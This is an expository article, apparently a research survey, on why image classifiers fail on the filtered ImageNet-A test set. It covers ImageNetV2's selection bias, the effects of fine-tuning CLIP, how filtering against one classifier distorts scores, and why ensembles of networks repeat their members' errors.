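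That explains only why hardening might not help. Xing and colleagues offer a possible reason why it would do harm. The usual method trains CLIP further on a labelled collection such as ImageNet, which is much narrower than the web data CLIP first learned from, and the model loses some of its general ability. When they instead hardened CLIP using a million image-text pairs from the web and its original training objective, it kept more of its accuracy on unaltered images across 14 datasets.

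If they are right, the extra training on ImageNet causes part of the damage and would do so even without the attacks. The audit can't settle this because it includes no CLIP model that received the same extra training on unaltered photographs.

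## Whether overfitting or the selection of images explains the drop

Xing and colleagues' suspicion that extra training on ImageNet harms CLIP is a version of an older idea, that classifiers do badly on ImageNet-A because they are overfitted to ImageNet. People use "overfitting" for at least four different claims here:

- The network has memorised its training photographs.
- Researchers have tuned their networks to ImageNet's public validation set by using it over and over.
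- The network has learned patterns that hold throughout ImageNet but fail on other photographs.
- ImageNet-A's creators fitted the test to one classifier's mistakes, so the low scores come partly from how they chose the photographs.

### Memorised photographs

Ordinary test results rule out memorisation as the main cause of the drop. A network that had only memorised its training photographs would do badly on any others, but standard networks do well on ImageNet's validation photographs, which they didn't train on.

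### Tuning to a public test set

The validation photographs can influence a network's design even though nobody is supposed to train on them. Suppose a team tries 100 versions of a network and publishes the one with the highest validation accuracy. Part of that version's lead is luck with those 50,000 photographs. After many teams have made such choices for years, published accuracies could be well above the networks' accuracy on new photographs.

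Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by collecting new photographs, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. They took candidates from Flickr that were uploaded at around the same time as ImageNet's own, and showed them in grids of 48 to Mechanical Turk workers, who clicked on every photograph that contained a given class. The resulting dataset, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photographs, ten for each class.

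A network's accuracy could fall on the new photographs for several reasons. Write S for its accuracy on the photographs actually in a test set, and P for its accuracy on the endless supply that the same collecting procedure could produce. Then

S_old − S_new = (S_old − P_old) + (P_old − P_new) + (P_new − S_new)

S_old − P_old is the effect of reusing the old test set. P_old − P_new is the effect of any difference between the two collection procedures, such as stricter workers. P_new − S_new is the effect of chance in drawing the new photographs. With 10,000 photographs, it rarely exceeds one percentage point.

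The networks lost roughly 10 to 14 points. These are some of the results:

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

If reuse had caused the drop, the newest networks should have lost the most, because their designers had years of earlier validation scores to learn from. In fact AlexNet, from 2012, lost more than PNASNet, from 2018. The line that best fits all the networks is

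accuracy on ImageNetV2 = 1.11 × accuracy on ImageNet − 20.2%

so each point gained on the old photographs brought slightly more than a point on the new ones. The ranking of the networks hardly changed either. Recht and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a popular set of tiny pictures in ten classes, where each point on the old test brought 1.69 points on the new one.

This doesn't completely rule out test-set reuse as a cause of the drop. Reuse could have inflated every network's score by about the same amount, which would produce the same line. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think it more likely that their photographs were slightly harder than the originals.

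The researchers had good reason to suspect that their choice of photographs caused the drop. They had recorded each photograph's selection frequency, the share of workers who clicked on it as an example of its class. From the same pool of candidates, they built two more test sets using photographs that more workers had clicked on. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below ordinary ImageNet on the main version, 3.2 points below on the second and 2.1 points above on the third, which used only the most popular photographs. The choice among correctly labelled photographs therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points, even though no classifier was used to select them.

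### A hidden bias in ImageNetV2

The main version of ImageNetV2 had an average selection frequency of 73%, compared with 71% for the original photographs. The new photographs should therefore have been about equally easy to classify, but accuracy still dropped.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the match was partly false, because Recht and colleagues had asked only about ten workers per photograph, which gives a noisy estimate. The paper compares the problem to matching two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only those fair coins that landed heads each time, the two piles appear to match. But when the remaining fair coins are flipped again, about half will land tails.

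The Flickr candidates included many poor examples of their class, while the original ImageNet photographs had already passed a check. When 75% of the workers clicked on a photograph, chance had therefore probably raised the score slightly if it was a Flickr candidate and lowered it slightly if it was an ImageNet original. Matching the two groups by score gave ImageNetV2 photographs that were less obvious examples of their class.

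A simplified model shows how slowly this problem shrinks. Suppose that selection frequencies among the candidates follow a bell-like curve (a beta distribution) with parameters a and b, and that those of the original photographs follow a similar curve shifted upwards. With n workers per photograph, the matched set is a mixture of the two. The share that still looks like unselected candidates is

(a + b) / (n + a + b)

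With a = b = 2 and ten workers, that share is 4/14, or 29%. With 40 workers it would still be 9%.

Engstrom and colleagues then measured the selection frequencies again, with 40 workers per photograph. The original photographs averaged 85.2% and the ImageNetV2 ones 80.7%. When they reweighted ImageNetV2 to match the original on the new measurements, the drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 5.7. Measurements from 40 workers still contain some noise. Correcting for it with the jackknife, a standard method, lowered the estimated drop to 4.6 points, and a fuller statistical model of the noise gave an estimate of 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

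They also tested the explanation on the original team's data, where nothing about the workers or the task had changed. Using five workers per photograph instead of ten should make the bias worse, and the drop did grow, from 12 points to 14.

The remaining 3.6 points could come from test-set reuse, from other differences between the photographs, or from both. Engstrom and colleagues couldn't separate the two. This uncertainty hardly matters for ImageNet-A, where the accuracy of standard networks falls from about 90% to about 2%. Even if reuse caused all 3.6 points, it would explain only about a twenty-fifth of that 88-point drop.

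### Patterns that hold only in ImageNet

A network can do well on new ImageNet-style photographs and still depend on ImageNet's peculiarities. ImageNetV2 can't reveal this because it copies ImageNet's collection procedure, including any peculiarities the procedure introduced. A better test is to take a model that wasn't trained on ImageNet, train it on ImageNet, and measure how its accuracy changes on other datasets.

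*The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on CLIP. The table gives results for a mid-sized version that cuts each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. "Artworks" is ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other depictions of ImageNet classes.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Artworks | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP as released | 68.4% | 61.9% | 77.6% | 50.1% |
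| After further training on ImageNet | 81.3% | 70.6% | 65.6% | 36.6% |
| Old and new weights averaged (WiSE-FT) | 82.5% | 73.1% | 75.1% | 47.6% |
| Hardened against pixel attacks (TeCoA) | 66.8% | 52.3% | 57.2% | 8.5% |

Further training raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 13 points and lowered it on ImageNet-A by 13.5. Memorisation can't explain this, because accuracy also rose by almost nine points on ImageNetV2, whose photographs were new to the model too. CLIP evidently learned something that holds for photographs collected the way ImageNet's were but misleads it on others. In a smaller version of CLIP, with 32-pixel patches, ImageNet accuracy similarly rose from 63.4% to 74.9%, while ImageNet-A accuracy fell from 32.7% to 22.5%.

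CLIP's loss of accuracy after training on ImageNet is the best evidence that overfitting, in some sense, contributes to the drop. However, ImageNet-A consists of mistakes made by networks trained on ImageNet, so CLIP may learn the same mistakes when it is trained on ImageNet, and results on ImageNet-A would then exaggerate the harm. But accuracy on artworks also fell, by 12 points.

WiSE-FT is a simple way to undo most of the damage. It blends the model's weights from before and after the further training:

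blended weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × new weight

where α is a number between 0 and 1, the same for every weight in the network. The blend is a single network, so it takes no longer to run than the original. For the version in the table, it recovered 11 of the 13.5 points lost on ImageNet-A and did slightly better on ImageNet than the fully retrained model.

The blend worked less well for the smaller CLIP. It recovered all but a tenth of a point of the lost accuracy on ImageNet-A, reaching 32.6%, but scored 70.2% on ImageNet, nearly five points below the retrained model. A value of α that favours the old weights preserves more of CLIP's old abilities but less of what it has just learned. Chopra and colleagues measured how far each method moved the smaller model's weights, relative to their original size. The figure was 0.38 for ordinary training on ImageNet and 0.08 for WiSE-FT. Across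 the methods they compared, models whose weights moved further tended to be less accurate on eight unrelated collections of images, such as pets and cars.

The table's last row also helps explain why hardened CLIP models do so badly on ImageNet-A, a question that Jia and colleagues' audit left open. TeCoA, which trains CLIP on ImageNet photographs altered by pixel attacks, lowered its accuracy by 41.6 points. Further training on unaltered ImageNet photographs lowered it by 13.5. The narrower training data may therefore account for about a third of the drop, as Xing and colleagues suspected, but the attacks appear to account for more. Three other hardening methods in the same comparison left CLIP with between 9.2% and 17.8%, also far below the 36.6% it kept when trained without attacks.

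### A test built from one network's mistakes

The fourth claim concerns the test itself. Selecting images that a network gets wrong can greatly lower its score. For example, a network that classifies 90% of 1,000 ordinary photographs correctly gets 100 wrong. If those 100 become the new test, the network scores 0% on it, although neither the network nor the photographs have changed.

Now give the 100 photographs to a second network that also gets 90% of the original 1,000 right. If its mistakes have nothing to do with the first network's, it will get about 90 of the 100 right. If the two networks make exactly the same mistakes, it will get none. In general,

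second network's accuracy = 1 − (number both get wrong) / (number the first gets wrong)

If 100 images are chosen because one network misclassifies them, and a second network misclassifies 60 of them, the second network scores 40%. The first network always scores 0% on images chosen this way, so only the scores of other networks are informative.

The real filter worked on a similar scale, keeping about 11% of the dragonfly photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded. Most dragonfly photographs on iNaturalist are therefore not especially hard for a ResNet-50, and its 2% accuracy on ImageNet-A does not predict how well it would classify a newly uploaded dragonfly photograph.

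The low scores of other networks need a different explanation. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, and it scored 2.2%. Because training starts from random weights, the new network differed from the one used to select the photographs. If the first network's failures had come from bad luck in its training run, the new one should have got most of the photographs right. It failed on nearly all of them, so the failures come from something the training runs have in common.

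The failures aren't specific to the ResNet design either. AlexNet, which wasn't used in the filtering, scored 1.8%, though it is a much weaker network and might fail on anything too hard for ResNet-50. DenseNet-121 is better evidence because its ordinary accuracy is close to ResNet-50's, and it scored 2.2%. Weaker models also don't always fail where a stronger one does. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a test of language models with questions that BERT, a Google model from 2018, had got wrong but that the weaker GPT-1 didn't reliably get wrong.

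If the networks made independent mistakes, DenseNet-121 would have scored about 90% instead of 2%. The gap measures how many mistakes they share. Selection still contributes heavily to the low score, because the same networks would score far higher on an unfiltered sample from the same websites. Filtering was needed to collect these failures, but it can't by itself explain why networks that weren't used in the filtering fail on the same photographs.

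These scores don't show why the networks make the same mistakes, because all of the networks learned from the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. The photographs in ImageNet-A might be hard for any network, or only for one that learned from ImageNet.

### Accuracy beyond what is expected

More accurate networks usually do better on every test, so a high score on unusual photographs doesn't by itself show that a network copes well with a distribution shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. They call it effective robustness:

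effective robustness = accuracy on shifted photographs − β(accuracy on ordinary photographs)

β is the accuracy on shifted photographs expected of a standard network with a given accuracy on ordinary photographs. It comes from a line fitted to the results of many standard networks, after rescaling the accuracies so that the points lay closer to a straight line.

For example, according to the line for ImageNetV2 given earlier, a network with 80% on ImageNet should get 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on ImageNetV2. Its effective robustness is 1.4 points if it gets 70%, and zero if it gets 68.6%.

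Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks. On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, a network's ordinary accuracy predicted its accuracy on the shifted photographs very closely. Techniques meant to make networks more robust mostly did not raise their accuracy above this prediction. The main exceptions were networks trained on much more data, and even those gained little. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes scored 2.1 points above the prediction, but a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images scored 0.2 points below it.

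### The bend at ResNet-50's accuracy

Taori and colleagues found that the relationship between accuracy on ImageNet-A and accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes bends sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy on the ordinary photographs, instead of following one line. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on those photographs were close to random guessing on ImageNet-A. Above that point, each additional percentage point on the ordinary photographs came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A.

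They attribute most of the bend to the filtering. They also conclude more broadly that filtering against a classifier selects photographs that are hard for existing models, but not necessarily harder in general. They compare this to Swag, a multiple-choice test of common sense whose creators filtered the questions against language models. When Swag appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%, but two months later BERT scored 86%.

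The bend is easy to reproduce with the 1,000 photographs from before. Suppose they can be ranked from easiest to hardest, and each network classifies every photograph correctly up to its own limit and none correctly after it. The filtering network classifies the first 900 correctly, which leaves the hardest 100 for the test.

| Right out of all 1,000 | Right out of the hardest 100 |
|---|---|
| 850 | 0 |
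| 900 (the filtering network) | 0 |
| 920 | 20 |
| 950 | 50 |
| 980 | 80 |

Weaker networks score zero, and beyond 900 each extra percentage point on the full set adds ten points on the test. This roughly matches the eight or more points that Taori and colleagues observed. The match isn't closer because ImageNet-A's photographs didn't come from ImageNet and real networks don't follow one perfect ranking.

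Recht and colleagues use a softer version of the same idea, with numbers for skill and difficulty:

chance of a right answer = Φ(network's skill − photograph's difficulty)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A network has a 50% chance of classifying an image correctly when its skill equals the image's difficulty, and an 84% chance when its skill is one unit higher. If difficulty follows a bell curve, the accuracies of different networks on two test sets fall on a straight line after suitable rescaling, which is roughly what happened with ImageNetV2. "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" offers the formula as an illustration and doesn't claim that it is the true explanation.

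The networks do share failures, even though the bend is an artefact. The bend appears only if their mistakes fall largely on the same photographs. If the mistakes were independent, there would be no bend, and a network with 85% accuracy on ordinary photographs would also get about 85% on the filtered ones.

Because the slope is steep, small differences in ordinary accuracy between recent models can go with large differences on ImageNet-A. In the step-by-step development of Perception Encoder, for example, ImageNet accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ImageNet-A accuracy by 14.5. Some of the larger gain may reflect a small general improvement magnified by the filtered test, rather than a special gain on difficult photographs. The slope also makes effective robustness an unstable measure on ImageNet-A, since an error of one point in a network's ordinary accuracy shifts its expected score by eight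 points.

### A model that breaks the ranking

CLIP, which came out after Taori and colleagues published their study, doesn't fit the trend for standard networks. The version that Chopra and colleagues used gets 68.4% on ImageNet, compared with ResNet-50's 76%. By the trend, it should be near chance on ImageNet-A, but it scores 50.1%. Further training on ImageNet raised its accuracy on ordinary photographs well above ResNet-50's, but its ImageNet-A accuracy fell, although the trend predicts a rise.

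Many photographs that networks trained on ImageNet misclassify aren't particularly hard for a model trained on captioned images from the web, so a single ranking from easy to hard can't describe both kinds of model. This suggests that ImageNet's photographs and labels cause a good part of the shared failures, and that selecting images that a ResNet-50 misclassified then concentrated those failures.

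The comparison somewhat favours CLIP. Its score on ordinary ImageNet may be lower because it must distinguish very similar classes by their names alone, and ImageNet-A's 200 classes avoid most such pairs. CLIP's accuracy on ordinary photographs of those 200 classes would be a fairer baseline, and the gap to ResNet-50 might be smaller there or even reversed. Still, this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between 2% and 50%, or the fall after further training.

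### Training on ImageNet-A

If ImageNet-A simply contained another kind of photograph with its own regularities, training on some of it should help with the rest. Hendrycks and colleagues trained their ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, about 6,000 photographs, and tested it on the other 1,500. It got less than 2% right, no better than before, and the right class was among its top five guesses for less than 5% of the photographs.

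The result counts against the idea that the network lacks one piece of knowledge that a few thousand examples could supply. On ObjectNet, by comparison, retraining only the last layer on eight photographs per class raised accuracy by ten points. The results may differ because the network's confusions on ImageNet-A are so varied that a correction learned from one photograph applies to very few others.

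The 6,000 photographs cover 200 classes, which is only about 30 per class, compared with nearly 1,300 per class in ImageNet's training set. One attempt with one fairly small network doesn't show that training on difficult photographs is useless. A larger collection, or a network that starts with better features, might produce a different result.

### Test photographs in the training data

The web images used to train some models may include photographs from ImageNet-A, perhaps with captions that name the object. This contamination could inflate the recent scores.

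Contamination alone is unlikely to explain an improvement this large. The mid-sized CLIP classifies about 3,760 of the 7,500 photographs correctly, compared with 163 for ResNet-50. For contamination to produce that whole gap, roughly half of ImageNet-A would have to be in CLIP's training data, and CLIP would have to have memorized those photographs, among hundreds of millions of others, well enough to classify them correctly. Many photographs online also have captions that don't mention the object.

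The Perception Encoder experiment gives a further reason for doubt. The training images stayed the same throughout, so their overlap with ImageNet-A, whatever its size, did not change, yet accuracy rose by 14.5 points. Some of the gain could come from better memory of the training photographs, but higher resolution would also help with new ones.

Neither argument rules out a smaller effect. The best models now score within a few points of each other, so an effect of that size would be enough to change their ranking. A direct check would be to search a model's training images for near-copies of ImageNet-A's photographs, remove the matching photographs from the test, and recompute the score. For models with private training data, outsiders would have to collect new photographs, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet. These would need to be taken after the model's training data ends and put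 through the same ResNet-50 filter.

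## Why ensembles make the same mistakes as their members

ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 both fail on about 98% of the photographs in ImageNet-A, which limits how much anyone can gain by combining such networks. An ensemble with M members computes an average for every class k:

average p_k = (p_k from member 1 + p_k from member 2 + … + p_k from member M) / M

Its answer is the class with the highest average. Suppose three networks have to decide whether a photograph shows a lynx, a Persian cat or a candle. On an ordinary photograph of a lynx, they might give these probabilities:

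| | Lynx | Persian cat | Candle | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 60% | 30% | 10% | Lynx |
| Network B | 35% | 55% | 10% | Persian cat |
| Network C | 40% | 10% | 50% | Candle |
| Average | 45% | 32% | 23% | Lynx |

Two of the three networks are wrong, but they prefer different wrong classes, so neither class gets enough support to beat "lynx". A harder photograph of a lynx might produce this instead:

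| | Lynx | Persian cat | Candle | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 20% | 70% | 10% | Persian cat |
| Network B | 30% | 60% | 10% | Persian cat |
| Network C | 10% | 80% | 10% | Persian cat |
| Average | 20% | 70% | 10% | Persian cat |

If every member gives "Persian cat" a higher probability than "lynx", the average must do so too, however many members there are.

### A lower loss with the same wrong answer

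Averaging does come with one guarantee. Networks usually learn by minimising the log loss, −log p, where p is the probability they give to the right class. The loss is zero when p is 100% and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Its graph is convex, which means that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below it. The loss at an average probability is therefore never higher than the average of the losses:

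−log((p_1 + … + p_M) / M) ≤ (−log p_1 − … − log p_M) / M

On the hard photograph, the networks give "lynx" 20%, 30% and 10%. Their losses are 1.61, 1.20 and 2.30, an average of 1.71. The ensemble gives "lynx" 20%, so its loss is 1.61, which is lower than that average, but its answer is still "Persian cat".

Accuracy has no such guarantee, because it depends only on which class comes first. An error counts as 1 whether the right class got 49% or 1%, and a function with a sudden step like this isn't convex. An ensemble can even do worse than its members. Suppose the image shows a lynx, and two networks give "lynx" 51% and "Persian cat" 49%, while a third gives them 5% and 95%. Two of the three are right, but the ensemble is wrong because the average is 36% lynx and 64% Persian cat. Its log loss is still lower than the members' average, at 1.03 against 1.45.

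Counting one vote per network would have given the right answer here, but voting can also increase the error rate. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, show that a majority vote can have up to twice the error rate of its average member. They also prove that the vote's error rate is no higher than the average member's if the ensemble is what they call competent. Competence means that, for any t up to one half, the share of members that are wrong about an image falls between t and one half at least as often as between one half and 1 − t.

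The condition held in all their tests, which used ordinary test data, but it can't hold for ResNet-50s on ImageNet-A. If the members average 2% accuracy, more than half of them can be right on at most 4% of the photographs, so on nearly all of them most members are wrong.

*Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* (Mattei and Garreau, 2023) shows that, with a convex loss, adding a member to an ensemble never makes the loss worse on average. For classification errors, under some technical conditions, extra members eventually help on images that an infinitely large ensemble would classify correctly and hurt on images that it would misclassify. A small ensemble sometimes gets one of these misclassified images right by chance, and this eventually becomes less likely as members are added.

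In one example, a network had to tell melanomas from harmless growths in images of skin. Overall accuracy showed no clear trend as the ensemble grew. Accuracy rose on the images where the answer the ensemble approached with more members was right, and fell on the others.

### Thirty ResNet-50s on ImageNet-A

In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, Lu, Osband and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) tested ensembles on ImageNet-A. They trained 30 ResNet-50s independently and formed ensembles of 1, 3, 10 and 30 of them. They compared these with single ResNets of 50, 101, 152 and 200 layers, and limited every model to ImageNet-A's 200 classes.

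Larger single networks were more accurate on ImageNet-A, but larger ensembles were not. The 200-layer network did clearly better than the biggest ensemble, although it has fewer than three times as many weights as one ResNet-50 and the ensemble has 30 times as many. Adding members did generally improve the ensembles' log loss, which is the effect that convexity guarantees. None of the models did well, and the team's own method, a small add-on network that estimates uncertainty, left the accuracy of the single ResNets about the same, below 10%.

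Lu and colleagues suggest that the ensembles may have failed because ImageNet-A's creators chose the photographs to fool a ResNet-50. This is plausible because the filter removed a photograph if even one of twenty predictions was right. A photograph that most ResNet-50s classify correctly was therefore unlikely to remain. Even an infinitely large ensemble of ResNet-50s would be wrong on nearly all the remaining photographs.

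But the ImageNet-A result would look the same if ensembles were bad at classifying unusual photographs in general. To separate the two explanations, researchers could filter the same pool of photographs once with ResNet-50s and once with vision transformers that are about as accurate on ordinary photographs. They could then test ensembles of each type of network on both sets, and compare each ensemble with single networks that match its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

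If the filter causes the gap, each ensemble should do at least as well as its matched single network on the set filtered with the other design, and worse only on the set filtered with its own. If ensembles are weak in general, they should do worse on both sets and on unfiltered photographs such as ObjectNet's. It's also possible that ensembles would gain almost nothing on either set, because the two designs share most of their failures. DenseNet-121's 2% accuracy on ImageNet-A makes this a serious possibility for networks trained only on ImageNet.

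Lu and colleagues also tested ensembles and single networks on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs that were not filtered with a ResNet-50. The ensembles again improved less with size than the single networks did. However, larger single networks are also more accurate on ordinary photographs, which could explain their advantage on corrupted ones.

### Ensembles and single networks of equal accuracy

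In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) accounted for ordinary accuracy by plotting it against accuracy on shifted images. They did this for 78 single ImageNet networks and 137 single CIFAR-10 networks, then added ensembles of four networks each. The ensembles fell on the same line as the single networks, and when the team fitted a separate line to each group, the coefficients differed by at most 1%. Ensembles therefore had no effective robustness beyond that of a single network with the same ordinary accuracy.

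The team also sorted the networks by accuracy and built each ensemble from four randomly chosen networks of similar accuracy, often with different architectures. These ensembles showed no extra robustness either.

On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of four small ResNets had nearly the same overall Brier score, another convex measure of error, as one wider network. Compared with a single small ResNet, both improved largely on the same images. The correlation between their image-by-image improvements was 0.81 on ordinary images and 0.76 on a newly collected test set.

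*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) supports this theoretically, using simplified models that fit only the final layer on top of random features. When the members have more than enough weights to fit their training data, an infinite ensemble makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The predictions of finite ensembles quickly approach those of a single model with the same total number of weights. The proof compares ensembles with wider models, not with deeper ones like those that did better in Lu and colleagues' tests.

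The main tests by Abe and colleagues used ImageNetV2, corrupted images and CINIC-10, which has CIFAR-10's ten classes but includes pictures from ImageNet. They did not use ImageNet-A, where the pattern seems different. If an ensemble of ResNet-50s followed the steep relation that Taori and colleagues found for single networks, a gain of even one point on ordinary photographs should have brought a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Lu and colleagues saw no gain, which supports their view that the filter is particularly hard on ensembles of ResNet-50s.

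### Disagreement as a warning sign

Even an ensemble that gets an image wrong would be useful if its members disagreed about it, since the disagreement could serve as a warning. Abe and colleagues tested this idea by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. They measure the uncertainty of a set of probabilities as

U = 1 − (p_1² + p_2² + … + p_K²)

which is zero when one class gets 100% and larger when the probabilities are spread out. Then

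U of the ensemble = average U of the members + variance between the members

The variance measures how much the members disagree. For the ordinary lynx photograph above, the members' average U is 0.56 and the variance is 0.08, which add up to the ensemble's 0.64. For the hard photograph, they are 0.45 and 0.01, which add up to 0.46. The members disagree less on the hard photograph, which the ensemble gets wrong, because they all make the same mistake.

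In the experiments, members disagreed more on shifted images than on ordinary ones. But when the members were equally uncertain on average about an ordinary image and a shifted one (the same average U), the variance was almost the same for both. Disagreement therefore added little information about the shift beyond the members' own uncertainty.

In *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) similarly found that disagreement between ResNet-50s trained on 200 ImageNet classes was a poor way to detect photographs unlike the training data. This held for all three collections of such photographs they tried.

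### Which networks make different mistakes

To find better combinations, researchers need to measure how far two networks' mistakes overlap. A common measure is error consistency, which *LAION-C* (2025), a test set for models trained on web data, uses to compare models with people. Two classifiers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Then

error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

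Two networks that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 68% of images by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 92%, their error consistency is (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.75. In *LAION-C*, error consistency between models and people ranges from 0.15 to 0.45, so their mistakes overlap only partly.

The correction for chance matters a lot on ImageNet-A because two networks with 2% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 96% of the photographs even if their few successes were unrelated. DenseNet-121's low score is better evidence of shared failures than this kind of agreement.

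Classifiers also share failures on ordinary ImageNet, but often because the label is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels over the 50,000 validation photographs and found 1,892 that all of them got wrong. If their mistakes were independent, there would be almost none. Of the missed photographs with a clear verdict from human relabelling, 61% had a wrong label and another 26% showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled photographs of a single object.

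Wrong labels can't explain the failures on ImageNet-A, because most of the photographs that standard networks get wrong there have correct labels. Guo estimates from one annotator's check of a sample that about 10% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong, close to the 11% in ordinary ImageNet.

Networks make more varied mistakes when their training differs more. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, showed this with 82 models. They paired a ResNet-50 with other networks and counted the ordinary ImageNet photographs that only one of the two got right. The count was lowest for a second ResNet-50 with different random starting weights. It rose for networks with different training settings, then architectures, then training objectives, and was highest for networks trained on different data.

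The gains from averaging followed the same order. Alone, the ResNet-50 scored 76.5% and ALIGN, a vision-language model from Google, scored 75.5%. Together they scored 83.4%. *MobileCLIP* (2023) reports that an ensemble of four CLIP models scored 81.7%, while the best single model scored 80.1%.

When networks in an ensemble disagree, the more confident one prevails, so diversity works best if each network is more confident on the images it gets right. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found this for the ResNet-50 and a small CLIP model. The ResNet-50 was relatively stronger on nature photographs, and CLIP on photographs of man-made things. The ResNet-50 alone got 76.2% accuracy and CLIP alone got 63.3%, but averaging their predictions raised accuracy to 77.7%. The team first adjusted each model's confidence to match its accuracy, because the averages worked less well without this step.

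These results fit Abe and colleagues' finding that mixing architectures adds no robustness. Nearly all of their networks were trained on the same photographs and labels, unlike ALIGN and CLIP.

### Members that use different cues

Different training data is one way to get members that rely on different cues, but researchers can also encourage this directly. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, explain why it can help even when the extra cues are misleading. In their example, two networks classify dogs, cows and camels. Both use the animal's shape, but one also uses the background and the other also uses the fur. The photograph shows a dog with brown, camel-like fur standing on grass:

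| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The average of the two networks' predictions is correct even though each network is wrong. Their shortcuts favour different classes, so averaging weakens their effect, while the evidence from shape in both networks supports the correct class.

Lin and colleagues tested WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of CLIP before and after further training on ImageNet, instead of averaging the two models' probabilities. On ImageNet-A, the averaged model correctly classified many photographs that both original models got wrong. These photographs outnumbered its net gain over the better of the two, so it must also have misclassified some that the better model got right. Lin and colleagues trace part of the problem to the retrained model, which is overconfident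 on unusual images and can therefore outweigh the original. Reducing this overconfidence during training raised WiSE-FT's accuracy by about 1.9 points on average across ImageNet-A and four other shifted test sets.

In *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021) deliberately built ensemble members that relied on different cues. One kind received only the edges in an image, which removes most texture. The other was a BagNet, a network that can only use small patches and so can't use overall shape. They trained the networks on 100 labelled images per class from two small collections. On one of these, STL-10, the correlation in which images two networks classified correctly was 0.55 for two standard networks and 0.21 for an edge network and a BagNet.

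Combining the edge network (56.3%) with the BagNet (52.0%) gave 61.4%, compared with 58.2% for two edge networks and 57.1% for two standard ones. But combining different types of network didn't always make up for one member's low accuracy. On CIFAR-10, where the BagNet scored only 42.2%, adding it to a standard network gave 53.0%, slightly less than the 54.0% from two standard networks.

Jain and colleagues also tested a case where one kind of member relies on a shortcut. They tinted the training images a different colour for each class, but the tint in the test images was unrelated to the class. The standard network scored 14.0%, the BagNet 13.1% and the edge network 56.0%. Averaging the edge network's predictions with those of a network that had learned the shortcut gave lower accuracy than using the edge network alone.

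A different method, co-training, worked much better. The two networks labelled extra images whose tint did not indicate their class, and each then learned from both networks' most confident labels. The BagNet's accuracy rose to 55.3%, compared with 13.5% when it learned only from its own labels. Members can correct each other this way only if the shortcut does not predict the class in the extra images.

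The most direct evidence on ImageNet-A comes from Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*. Their ensembles used a later version of the DeiT vision transformer, first trained on ImageNet-21K. All the members shared its frozen early layers, and only the last two layers differed. During training, an extra term penalised a pair of members for agreeing:

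penalty = −log(p(1 − q) + q(1 − p))

Here p and q are the probabilities that the two members assign to the class one of them predicts. If both assign it 90%, the penalty is 1.71, and if one assigns it 90% and the other 10%, the penalty is 0.20. The penalty was weighted most heavily on training photographs that the ensemble was getting wrong, so the members could still agree on easy ones.

A single network scored 37.9% on ImageNet-A. An ensemble of fifty networks trained in the usual way, with different random starts, reached only 38.8%. Varying the networks' training settings raised this to 42.5%, and training them to disagree raised it to 50.6%. Training them to disagree lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet from 85.4% to about 83.7%, while varying the settings did not.

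Disagreement may not have caused the whole gain. With five members, the method scored 42.4% when it compared one random pair at each step, but 37.6%, no better than a single network, when it compared all pairs. Rubinstein and colleagues also noticed that using random pairs sometimes helped even without the penalty.

The small gain from ordinary ensembling shows that the problem isn't limited to ResNet-50s. But the ensemble's members were unusually similar because they shared most of their layers, so an ensemble of fully separate transformers might have gained more.

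The table compares the gains from these experiments.

| Members | Test images | Best single model | Ensemble | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
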